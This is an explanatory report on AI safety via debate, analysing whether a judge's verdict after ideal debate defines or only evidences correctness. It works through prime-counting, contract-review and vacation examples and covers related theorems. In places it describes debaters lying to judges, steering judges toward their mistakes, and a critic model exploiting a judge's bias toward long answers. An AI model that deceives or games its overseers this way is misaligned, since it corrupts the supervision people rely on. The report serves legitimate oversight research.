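# The judge's verdict after ideal debate as a definition of the correct answer

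## The debate game and the definition of a correct answer it implies

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system. The judge is meant to be a person, though experiments often use a weaker AI instead.

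Training usually relies on a standard of correctness that exists before training starts, such as an answer key or a set of tests that a program must pass. Debate instead relies only on the judge's verdict, so anyone who trains a system this way in effect defines a correct answer as one the judge would endorse after both sides had argued as well as possible. This report calls such an answer the verdict after ideal debate.

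### Why let a verdict decide

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. Nobody can demonstrate others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. In a third group of tasks, the finished answer looks fine but contains a flaw the person will not spot, so the person's approval stops working as a training signal. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the example of the Go program AlphaGo. Some of its moves looked like mistakes to human experts, so rewarding only the moves that experts liked would have trained it not to play them.

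*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Much recent progress in AI came from tasks that can be checked automatically, such as against a numerical answer or a test suite for code, but no automatic check covers this research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for small subgroups and write up the most surprising one, and even an expert would struggle to catch this by reading the output.

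A training run still needs a reward for every answer, even one that nobody can check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), who trained a Gemini model by debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that if correct labels existed, people would train on them and skip the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper from OpenAI, makes the same point and adds that if there is no other source of truth to train on, there is also none to grade the debate against.

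Beth Barnes, who worked on debate experiments at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a single debate gives no particular reason to believe the winner. The behavior that debaters learn from training on many debates is what matters. If training goes well, it pushes them towards optimal play, in which each debater makes the statements most likely to win against the best possible replies. The word "ideal" in the definition refers to this optimal play rather than to any transcript that somebody has actually read.

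### The rules of the 2018 game

The simplest version goes like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each maximizes its own chance of winning.

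The judge also needs an instruction in plain language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, users can take the answer from step 2 and skip the argument.

Although that instruction uses the word "true", the score depends only on the judge's opinion of what is true. The designers considered rewarding both debaters when both argued honestly, but dropped the idea because "we have no a priori definition of honesty". Debaters rewarded for agreement that sounds honest could tell matching lies. The announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), similarly expresses the hope that competition may reward debaters for separating good arguments from bad, although the designers have no prior mechanism for telling them apart.

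### The definition as a formula

Start with a yes-or-no matter: is *a* the right answer to the question *q*? One debater argues for *a* and speaks first, the other argues against it. Write H(q, a, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) = 1 if the judge, after reading the n statements, rules for *a*, and 0 if the judge rules against it. Then *a* is correct, according to the verdict after ideal debate, when

∃s₀ ∀s₁ ∃s₂ ∀s₃ … H(q, a, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) = 1

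In words, there is an opening statement s₀ such that, for every reply s₁, there is a further statement s₂ such that, for every reply s₃, and so on to the end, the judge rules for *a*. With no statements, the judge answers unaided. With one, the judge checks a supporting argument. With two, that argument has to survive every objection the opponent could raise. If the number of statements may grow with the size of the question, formulas of this shape cover the large class of problems called PSPACE.

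Negating the formula shows that *a* fails exactly when the opponent has a winning reply to everything the other side says. So one side always has a winning strategy, and the definition returns yes or no for every question, including questions that have no good answer. The formula contains no term for whether *a* is true, and it depends on the world only through H.

For open-ended questions, the opponent can also name a rival answer as a move, and *a* has to beat every alternative the opponent could name. Irving and colleagues point out that this finds the best answer if the judge can rank pairs of answers. The ranking also has to be consistent. If a judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Hawaii and Hawaii to Bali, each answer loses to another and none is correct.

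Real judges often finish a debate 70 percent sure. To handle them, Kovařík and Carey let the judge end with a probability p between 0 and 1, and replace "there is" with a maximum and "for every" with a minimum. If the debater who wants a high number speaks first and the other speaks last, optimal play produces

v₁ = max over s₀, min over s₁, …, max over sₙ₋₂, min over sₙ₋₁ of p(q, s₀, …, sₙ₋₁)

and if they swap places it produces v₂, the same expression with every max and min exchanged. v₁ is never larger than v₂, because whoever speaks later can react. Kovařík and Carey choose the speaking order at random and reward each debater for giving an answer closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent's. Under those rules every answer between v₁ and v₂ is optimal, so the definition can hand back a range and not a number.

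The range of optimal answers can be wide, and the truth can lie outside it. In one of their examples, with numbers added here, a panel has two switches, each on with probability 0.1, and the question is whether exactly one is on. Both are on, so the correct answer is no. Each debater makes one true statement, which may be irrelevant, and the judge updates correctly on it without considering why the debater chose it. When the "yes" side speaks last, it can always leave the judge knowing about just one switch. The other is probably off, so the judge gives yes a probability of 0.9. When the "no" side speaks last, the "yes" side does best by opening with an irrelevant statement. The "no" side then does the same, and the judge stays at the starting probability of 0.18. Every optimal answer therefore lies between 0.18 and 0.9, although the true value is 0.

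### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. They then argue as follows:

| Statements so far | Latest statement | The judge favors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob: Bali | Bali, which sounds warmer |
| 3 | Alice: your passport won't arrive in time for Bali | Alaska |
| 4 | Bob: expedited passport service takes two weeks | Bali |

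Working backwards from the last statement gives the verdict after ideal debate. In a debate of four statements, Bob moves last and can answer the passport objection, so Alice needs a different one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers the objection that Bali is too hot. The reply in the paper is that this traveler prefers too hot to too cold, and when the Alaska side adds that Alaska is pleasant in summer, the reply is that it is January. If Bob has a reply that satisfies the judge for everything Alice could say third, Alaska loses at length four, and a well-trained Alice would never have opened with it. In a debate of three statements, Alice moves last, so the passport objection goes unanswered and Alaska beats Bali. In a debate of two, Bali wins because it is warmer.

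"The judge would endorse Bali after ideal debate" is neither true nor false until someone supplies a stopping rule. Under Irving and colleagues' rule, the debate ends when a debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. They explicitly reject stopping when the judge feels ready, because after two statements the judge might think Bali is obviously right, having forgotten about the passport. In ideal play, the resigning debater's expectation is correct, so the rule selects a verdict that no further statement could overturn.

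That rule is sensible, but nothing guarantees that such a verdict exists. Alice might object that expedited service costs too much, Bob might reply that the flight will dominate the cost, and the exchange might continue indefinitely. Kovařík and Carey construct questions on which the judge is very confident after each statement and reverses after the next. Irving and colleagues accept that debate has failed if the final statements still swing the judge, and they suggest asking for the judge's opinion during the debate to check for this. Kovařík and Carey add a second check, which is to swap the speaking order. In their model, if the judge's final beliefs differ between the two orders, at least one optimal answer is wrong by at least half the difference.

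Suppose Alice's second statement in the vacation example had been "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues would have the judge rule for Bob, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska and Alice has abandoned Alaska. Bob would win whether or not Bali is better than Hawaii. If Hawaii is the best destination, an ideal Alice would have opened with it. The verdict in an actual debate can therefore differ from the verdict after ideal debate even if nobody deceives the judge.

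### What else somebody has to fix

Length is only one of the open settings. Before the definition names a single answer, someone has to choose all of these:

- The judge. Different people find different statements convincing, so strictly there is one definition per judge. Kenton and colleagues use a weaker Gemini model, sample its ruling eight times and pay out the average, so that six votes out of eight earn 0.75. "The verdict" in their system is a fraction.
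- The judge's instructions. Theirs direct the judge to rule on whether the final answer is correct, and not on the quality of the reasoning. A judge with the opposite instruction would fail a right answer that rests on a bad argument.
- The statements that debaters may make. In early runs without a word limit, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' game wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge had a bias towards length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance.
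- The length of the debate, the stopping rule and who speaks last.
- The evidence that debaters can show. In an image game that Irving and colleagues tried informally, the judge cannot see the picture and each debater may reveal one pixel of it. Everything else the debaters say could be a lie.
- Ties. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that ties will be common if truth wins, since contradicting a true statement would lose. Kovařík and Carey break ties at random, and on a strict application of the definition a coin toss would then decide which of two evenly matched answers is correct.

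Whether the judge may interrupt also seems to matter. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate between computer scientists in which lay judges sided with the liar because they had misunderstood the question and the honest debater could not tell. In a later debate on a different question, a lay judge could ask for clarification throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Two debates are too few to show that interruption made the difference, but the honest debater in the first could not have corrected the misunderstanding, however skilled, without some way to learn what the judges were thinking.

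### How should the judge decide?

The instruction to reward "the most useful true thing" doesn't specify how a judge gets from a transcript to a ruling. For example, Alice and Bob might debate the total of the list 3, 8, 5, 9 before a judge who has time to add only one pair of numbers. Alice says the total is 25, and Bob says it is 26. Alice then says the first pair adds up to 11 and the second to 14. Bob disputes the second figure and says it is 15. The judge adds 5 and 9, gets 14, and now knows that Bob made a false statement, but still needs a rule for deciding who won.

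The obvious policy, ruling for whichever answer now seems more likely to be true, gives the judge little basis for a decision, because the judge knows only that the second pair makes 14. Nobody has verified that the first pair makes 11, and if it made 12, Bob's total of 26 would be right. Bob's false statement makes him a less credible witness, but it is only weak evidence against 26. The judge could instead trust whoever answers first, having learned that they are usually truthful. Alice would then win whatever she said, so she would have no incentive to break the sum into checkable pieces or to stay truthful.

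If the judge's instruction is instead to treat any unchallenged statement as conceded, the 11 stands, 11 and 14 make 25, and Alice wins. This instruction makes the game work on sums, but it also favors a debater who saves a bold claim for the last turn, when the opponent can no longer challenge it. One fix is to count an unchallenged statement only to the extent that the opponent still had time to attack it, so a claim made at the very end counts for nothing. Another option is for the judge to rule against the first debater who says something recognizably false. Bob loses under that instruction too, but the safest strategy becomes saying as little as possible, and a debater who announces a total and refuses to explain it will never be caught.

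Each of these instructions is a different H, and so a different definition of a correct answer. The phrase "the judge would endorse it" is also ambiguous, because endorsing an answer could mean believing it or awarding it the win. A good instruction may deliberately have the judge award the win to an answer the judge doesn't believe, or deny it to one the judge does. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge punish misleading behavior once the opponent has exposed it, even if the outcome leaves the original question open, and reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a debater who rests a claim on a bare majority, 50 supporting papers out of 99, loses as soon as the opponent shows that a single error would overturn it. The debater loses even though the judge might well believe the claim, because the rule is meant to make debaters bring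 sturdier arguments. The formula is defined in terms of wins, so endorsing an answer here means awarding it the win.

### The definition reading and the evidence reading

It is unclear how the verdict relates to correctness, and there are two possible readings. On the definition reading, an answer is correct because the judge would endorse it after ideal debate, and there is no further fact that the verdict could get wrong. On the evidence reading, correctness is independent of the verdict, which is only good evidence of it. Both readings allow that actual debates can end in a false verdict, since actual debaters miss arguments, but only the evidence reading allows that an ideal debate could.

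The founding papers contain wording that supports both readings. The remark about having no prior definition of honesty supports the definition reading, as does another passage in the 2018 paper, where Irving and colleagues are glad that no player earns a reward for fooling the human, partly because "we do not know what that means a priori". *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* goes further and describes any alignment scheme as both a training algorithm and "a proposed definition of what it means to be aligned". Irving was most explicit in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), where he said that what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time is a sort of definition, though a strange one, because no one can think for that long. Debate is supposed to be a definition that can also be run as an algorithm.

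The evidence reading has at least as much support. The 2018 paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. It is hard to see what the claim could mean on the definition reading, because an answer that survived every possible refutation would not be a lie. Irving and colleagues also warn that successful lies could be disastrous. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses the label "Hypothesis" for the statement that optimal play leads to true and useful answers, which would be odd if the statement were true by definition. It also says that where people cannot give the right answer, "the right answer exists as a meaningful concept".

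The definitional remarks are mostly about alignment, or what people want, while the talk of lies is mostly about facts. The two might be reconciled if the verdict defines the correct answer to questions about what people want and is evidence of the correct answer to questions of fact. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* itself observes that machine learning models cannot cleanly separate facts from values, and most questions worth debating mix them.

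The later mathematical work does not use a single reading either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the example of a long legal contract and state that "correctness is defined by human judgement". Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, repeat the example in nearly the same terms. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note this practice but instead begin with a function that assigns every statement a truth value, which neither the AI nor the human can look up. Kovařík and Carey also start from an independent truth and call the distance between it and the winning answer the "debate error". If the verdict after an ideal debate defined the correct answer, that error would be zero in every ideal debate.

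In the contract case, a person's judgments of the many small passages define the correct answer. The theorems show that a debate's outcome agrees with those judgments, so the verdict is evidence of the correct answer rather than its definition.

The vacation question shows why the choice between these readings matters. Plausibly, the best destination for a traveler is whatever that traveler would endorse after hearing everything relevant. But the verdict for Bali rests on Bob's claim that expedited passport service takes two weeks, and whether that is true doesn't depend on what the traveler would endorse. If the service really takes six weeks and Alice can't show this to the judge, ideal debate still ends with a verdict for Bali, and the traveler stays home because the passport arrives too late. Bali was still the correct answer under the definition reading, but under the evidence reading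 it was a mistake that no available argument could expose.

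## Counting primes and checking a long contract: answers built from many small judgments

The best vacation depends partly on the traveler, so one could argue that the traveler's verdict makes an answer correct. But there are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) whatever anyone thinks. Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how a judge who can only do short sums and check whether a single number is prime can decide the correct count, even when working it out alone would take far too long.

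### The halving game

Alice states how many primes are in a range. To support her total, she has to say how many are in each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. Bob names the half he thinks she got wrong. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge then tests whether that number is prime.

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16.

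| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice has ended up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes between 1 and 8, but she would still have lost. If a total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong too, so Bob always has a false claim to pursue. If Alice's total is too low, the same process ends with her denying that some prime is prime. If she says 6 and splits it correctly each time, Bob has no false claim to pursue, so an ideal Alice opens with 6.

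The judge had to check four sums and test one number. That saves little work on a range of 16, but each extra split doubles the range a debate can cover. About 10³⁰ numbers have up to 100 binary digits. The best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10¹⁵ steps to count the primes among them, while a debate would need 100 splits.

### A judge who thinks 15 is prime

If the judge in the same debate wrongly believes that 15 is prime but is right about every other number, Alice can make exactly the claims in the table and this time win. If she opens with the true total of 6, Bob disputes the same ranges as before until she has to say that 15 is not prime, and the judge rules against her. Because the total of 7 survives every challenge, the verdict after ideal debate is that there are seven primes up to 16.

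In general, let h(k) = 1 if the judge would call k prime and 0 otherwise. Optimal play in the halving game returns

h(1) + h(2) + … + h(16)

which is the number of numbers that the judge would call prime. It equals the true count if the judge is right about every number, or if the mistakes happen to cancel. A judge who also thought that 13 was composite would be back at 6.

If the judge's verdict defined the correct answer, seven would be correct for this judge. That is absurd, so for arithmetic the verdict can only be evidence of the correct answer, and it is only as reliable as the judge's smallest judgments.

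Making mistakes rare doesn't help much. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a judge who takes one composite in a thousand for a prime would add about 920 to the total. The debaters also choose which number the judge tests, and whoever benefits from a mistake will steer towards it. A judge who is wrong about one number in a million will therefore be wrong in far more than one debate in a million. The judge above might reconsider if the rules let Bob add that 3 × 5 = 15, but the halving game ends before he can.

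### The PSPACE theorem

Prime counting is one case of a general theorem. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. "Are there more than a thousand primes in this range?" belongs to PSPACE because a computer can go through the numbers one at a time and remember only a running total. The question of who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns also belongs to PSPACE.

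Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives the correct answer in a debate of polynomial length. The short proof uses a textbook result that turns every PSPACE question into a formula of the kind in the previous section. The formula ends with a polynomial-time test, which serves as the judge.

Under the theorem, we can choose a judge for each problem who makes debate work. For prime counting, that judge adds correctly and recognizes primes. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular person is that judge. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum essay, describes the assumed judge as perfect except for having limited resources, and able to spot what is wrong with an argument given enough information.

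The essay also objects that this judge has to treat unchallenged claims as conceded, as in the earlier example of adding four numbers. It argues that debates before a judge who weighs each claim on its merits would more naturally settle only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof the judge can check alone. On that view, later rounds of a debate expose dishonest arguments but don't add computing power.

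The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited abilities. Alice has to know the number of primes in every range, and Bob has to know which half she got wrong. If the error came from a single number and Bob could only guess, he would find it with probability 1/16 in the example above, and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for numbers of up to 100 binary digits. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and don't expect practical training to produce debaters who can handle everything in PSPACE.

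### A contract too long to read

Most questions people would like to put to AI debaters have no equivalent of a primality test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an AI that drafts laws or contracts. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but paying experts to read an entire contract to produce one training label would be far too expensive. The researchers take human judgment as the standard of correctness here because people have to interpret what a contract means, in the worst case in court.

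Their theory, doubly-efficient debate, represents human judgment by a human oracle, H. H is a black box that takes a short question, such as "Does this passage say what the parties agreed?", and returns a person's yes or no. In the previous section H ruled on a whole debate, but here it answers one small question at a time.

A procedure M is a set of instructions for combining many of H's answers. For a contract of 10,000 passages, M might be to ask H about each passage and approve the contract if every answer is yes. M applied to H is the reference computation, M(H), which defines the answer the debate should reach, though nobody intends to run it.

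A protocol decides a class of questions relative to H if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever M(H) is yes, Alice, who argues for yes, has a strategy that wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Whenever M(H) is no, Bob has a strategy that keeps Alice's chance of winning down to at most s, whatever she does.

Here c has to be above one half and s below it. If H always gives the same answer to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues achieve c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins. Their simplest protocol works like this:

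1. Alice writes out the complete run of M, including the answer she says H would give about each passage.
2. Bob points to one place where he says she made a mistake.
3. The judge looks only at that place, puts the question to a real person if it calls for one, and rules for Alice if her entry was right.

If Alice's record is accurate, every entry Bob could point to will pass a check. If her final result is wrong, some entry is wrong too, and Bob can find it by running M himself. The debaters don't consult anyone while they do this, because the theory assumes they can predict what a person would say. They can still lie about what that person would say, so the judge has to ask a real person.

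The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the work required of both the honest debater and the people who answer questions. An honest debater needs only slightly more time than M would, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. People answer the same number of questions however long the contract is. The AI can also write the contract and the case for it, provided that people could in principle check the whole case.

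This theory defines the correct answer as M(H), and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that ideal debate returns M(H). Which contracts count as correct therefore depends on the choice of M. A contract can pass the procedure above even though one clause sets a notice period of 30 days and another, 800 clauses later, sets it at 60. A procedure that also asks H about every pair of passages would catch the contradiction, but it would require about 50 million questions. The judge's work in the debate is about the same under either procedure, since Bob still points to a single entry, but the debate can only uncover mistakes that M would have checked for.

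Irving and colleagues also say it is unclear whether a debate that zooms in on one consideration gives the right result in general. It works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as they do in the prime-counting example.

### How little the judge has to look at

The trick of having one debater write everything down while the other points to a mistake is very general. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and transcript combined, that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

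They illustrate it with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that computes an answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the output Alice claimed for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the pointer takes 20 bits and the other three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits.

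The main theorem is that a judge can decide every problem that debate can efficiently decide by inspecting a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed hint for each question length. Judges can't do much better, because they have to inspect at least log n bits when the answer depends on every bit of the question.

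This is good news for the cost of supervision, since human time is expensive, but it is less reassuring about accuracy. *Debate is efficient with your time* assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge that is a fixed program and never misreads anything. When the verdict on a million steps depends on inspecting one gate, a judge who misjudges that gate gets the whole question wrong, as the judge who took 15 for a prime did.

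### Why the theorems have to hold for any judge

Computer scientists had efficient ways of checking long computations well before anyone proposed debate. In an interactive proof, a single powerful prover answers questions from a checker who doesn't trust it. A theorem from the early 1990s shows that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE without a second prover to argue back.

But the proof depends on knowing what is inside the computation, because it rewrites a formula made of yes-or-no parts as a polynomial and then evaluates the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. A person's judgment can't be evaluated this way. A lawyer can say whether a passage is acceptable, but not what the answer would be if the value of the passage were 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false once a computation can consult a black box.

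A result relativises if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. Results about human judgment need this property because nobody can write down the rule people judge by. Debate has this property, so Alice and Bob can play the same game, with the same winning strategies, whether the final test is a calculation or a question to a lawyer.

This generality also limits what the theorems can establish. Because they hold for every H, they hold for an H who believes that 15 is prime and for one who approves every passage without reading it. Ideal debate returns M(H) in both cases, so the proofs cannot depend on whether H's answers are any good.

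Debate is not the only way to arrive at M(H). Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable AI models, one of them truthful, and they construct interactive proofs with a single prover that work even when the computation consults a black box. These proofs require either that the computation tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers from the box or that the box have a particular algebraic structure. When a single prover is enough, the correct answer is still M(H), even though there is no debate for the judge to decide. This suggests that in this line of work the reference computation defines the correct answer, and debate is one method of computing it.

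### When a few judgments can tip the answer

Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let H be random, which means asking a randomly chosen person. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgment. Suppose Alice excludes a study and says that three quarters of people would find it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The protocol uses the fraction of people who think the study is flawed and doesn't determine whether it really is.

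Randomness gives Alice a new way to cheat. Irving and colleagues had noticed this in simulations that involve chance, where a dishonest debater could choose each random event so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is very unlikely. With random raters, Alice could pretend that each of a thousand close calls happened to go her way. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this by having both debaters generate the randomness. Each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum decides the call. If either debater picks at random, the result is random.

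A harder problem is that small errors add up. If the debaters' estimate of H is off by a tiny amount on each of T steps, the final result can be completely wrong. The theorem therefore requires a Lipschitz condition on M, which limits how much the result can change when H changes a little. For some number K and any other oracle H′,

|P(M(H) = yes) − P(M(H′) = yes)| < K × (the largest difference between H and H′ on any single question)

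where the difference on a single question is the difference in the probability of a yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of many answers with their parity, meaning whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Take 1,000 people, and suppose that each answer has a 0.1 percent chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected share of yeses shifts by at most 0.1 percentage points. The parity comes out right only about 57 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. They comment that it is almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic, because one person's error can reverse it.

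The contract procedure above can fail the condition too. Suppose M asks one randomly chosen person about each of the 10,000 passages and requires a yes every time. The contract always passes if everyone approves of every passage, but it passes only about 37 percent of the time if one person in 10,000 would object to each passage. M could instead take a majority vote of many raters on each passage. This removes the problem where most people agree but not where people are evenly split, and the passages that split people are probably the ones that end up in court.

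The number of human answers needed grows with K², so the protocol only saves effort if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. If K doesn't grow at all, the number of answers is constant, but it can still be large. With the figures in the written protocol and K = 1, settling one disputed judgment takes about 20 million human answers. A more careful proof could presumably reduce that number a lot, but the current theorem only describes how the number grows and doesn't show that the protocol is practical.

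All of this assumes that an honest debater can work through the whole argument. M. Li and colleagues study claims that break into subclaims, and those into more subclaims, until there are too many for even the debaters to check. Bob may then know that Alice is wrong without knowing where, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Li and colleagues show that he can still catch her if her argument has enough slack.

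Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a misdescribed one. The number 4 is the sensitivity of her argument, which Li and colleagues write as ρ and define precisely through a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. With d layers of subclaims, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in ρᵈ, so repeating the debate somewhat more than ρᵈ times will almost certainly expose her. With three layers and 99 items under each claim, ρᵈ is 64, while checking everything would mean checking 970,299 items.

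In this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, and this guarantee holds for each individual question. The earlier prover-estimator protocol guaranteed honesty only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that can use human judgment only as a black box for answering questions must ask at least on the order of ρᵈ questions to find a flawed subclaim. Doing better would require an assumption about how people judge.

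The limit affects which answers debate can deliver. A single bad passage overturns the claim "every passage is correct", so the claim has the highest possible sensitivity, and ρ equals the number of passages. That doesn't matter as long as Bob can read all 10,000 himself. But if each passage depended on an argument too large for Bob to search, random checks would hardly ever find the misplaced comma. The protocol would then make Alice lose for relying on such a fragile claim, even if the contract was perfect.

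### Humans consulting HCH

For a question like "Where should I go on vacation?", which has no list of passages to go through, one proposal for M is to let people decide how to break the question up. This proposal is called HCH, a recursive name short for "humans consulting HCH", and its definition is recursive too. HCH is the answer a person would give if they could put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who could put still smaller questions to further copies, and so on. One copy of the traveler might look up flight prices, while another compares climates and a third checks travel restrictions. Barnes explained HCH on AXRP as a model of a good answer, meaning what a person would say with more thought and more resources.

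Paul Christiano devised amplification, a training method meant to approximate HCH. A model learns to imitate a person who does small tasks. A person then answers harder questions with that model's help, a new model learns to imitate the pair, and the process repeats. Each round adds a layer to the tree of questions. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better. They note that PSPACE has two standard definitions, one through games of polynomial length and the other through recursion of polynomial depth. Debate resembles the games and amplification resembles the recursion, so in theory the two methods should be able to answer the same questions.

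Christiano put the connection more directly in July 2020, in a comment under abramdemski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020). He wrote that in the limit the two "seem equivalent" and gave one reason in each direction, each only a clause long. Spelled out, they go roughly like this, with X minutes for each person:

- HCH can work out the verdict after ideal debate. A copy who receives an unfinished debate passes each possible next statement to another copy and reports which one leads to a win. A copy who receives a finished debate spends X minutes judging it.
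- A debate can work out what HCH would say. Alice states HCH's answer, along with the answers that the person at the top would have received from the copies. Bob picks one that she has misreported, and the debate moves down to that copy. It ends with a single person's X minutes of work, which the judge can check.

This shows that each method can simulate the other, but they can still give different answers to the same question. The debate in the second case is about what HCH would say about the vacation, and a debate about the vacation itself could end differently. In the halving game, the person who believes at a glance that 15 is prime makes the total 7. In HCH, the same person might ask a copy whether 3 divides 15, hear that it does, and arrive at 6. A debate about what HCH would say then also returns 6. So "the verdict after ideal debate" and "the answer HCH would give" are different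 definitions, even if a debate can be set up to compute either one.

Debate also requires less of people than HCH does. A comment under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* distinguishes two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that big questions break down into small ones. HCH needs the strong version, in which a person can find a good breakdown of any question unaided. The weak version is enough for debate, because the AI debaters have to find the breakdown and a person only has to check each step once it is presented. The weak version still assumes that a good breakdown exists. The gap between the versions depends on how much searching one allows, since enough copies of the person in HCH could try every possible breakdown.

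It is also unclear whether HCH should be the standard, since a large tree of copies of one person still has that person's blind spots. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* calls HCH a potential gold standard for very good answers, but expresses uncertainty both about that and about whether debate approximates it.

### Is the reference computation any good?

In June 2025 a reader named Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people reliably rated gloomy-sounding claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. The question came up under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post introducing the prover-estimator protocol. In his reply, Irving described debate and amplification as ways of speeding up a huge computation. Instead of letting debaters choose which branch to follow, one could in principle follow all of them and do the full exponential amount of work. The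 safety of debate then comes down to two questions:

1. Is the full computation safe, along with every slightly altered version of it?
2. Does training by debate actually produce one of these versions?

The full computation is M(H). Irving asks about altered versions because training will never reproduce M(H) exactly. The debaters will miss some arguments, and a model trained on a limited number of human answers will usually stand in for H. The result will at best be close to M(H), so everything close to M(H) has to be acceptable too.

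Nearly all the theorems in this section are about an idealized version of question 2, in which training finds optimal play. The Lipschitz condition is somewhat relevant to question 1, since it keeps the nearby computations from giving very different results. But if M(H) is badly wrong, the condition only implies that the nearby computations are badly wrong too.

Irving answered Steiner that systematic bias can make the first part fail before the second comes up. He was worried about safety research done by AI. People like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work, and many organizations plan to use methods like debate to supervise that research. If H leans towards approving such schemes, M(H) will approve bad ones, and flawless debaters will return that approval. He mentioned that some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already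 listed as an open problem whether their results extend to an H that is wrong on some set of questions.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a later research plan, treats M(H) more cautiously than the contract example does. It describes M as an extremely expensive computation "hypothesised to produce correct output", such as constructing every possible breakdown of a claim, following each one to the bottom, and asking human judges about every item there. This makes the correctness of M(H) a hypothesis rather than a definition. The paper's forum version also lists "good human input" as a separate requirement, alongside debate itself and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

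In the prime count, M(H) is the number of numbers that the judge would call prime. Whether that equals six depends on the judge, and no theorem about debate can settle it. The definition reading fits the contract better, because a contract's meaning does depend on how people interpret it. But the interpretation that counts is that of the court that hears the dispute, whereas H in the protocol is a rater who looked at one sentence. If raters reliably misread some kind of indemnity clause, the clause will pass under M(H) in every contract, and ideal debate will give the same result, even if a court would read the clause differently.

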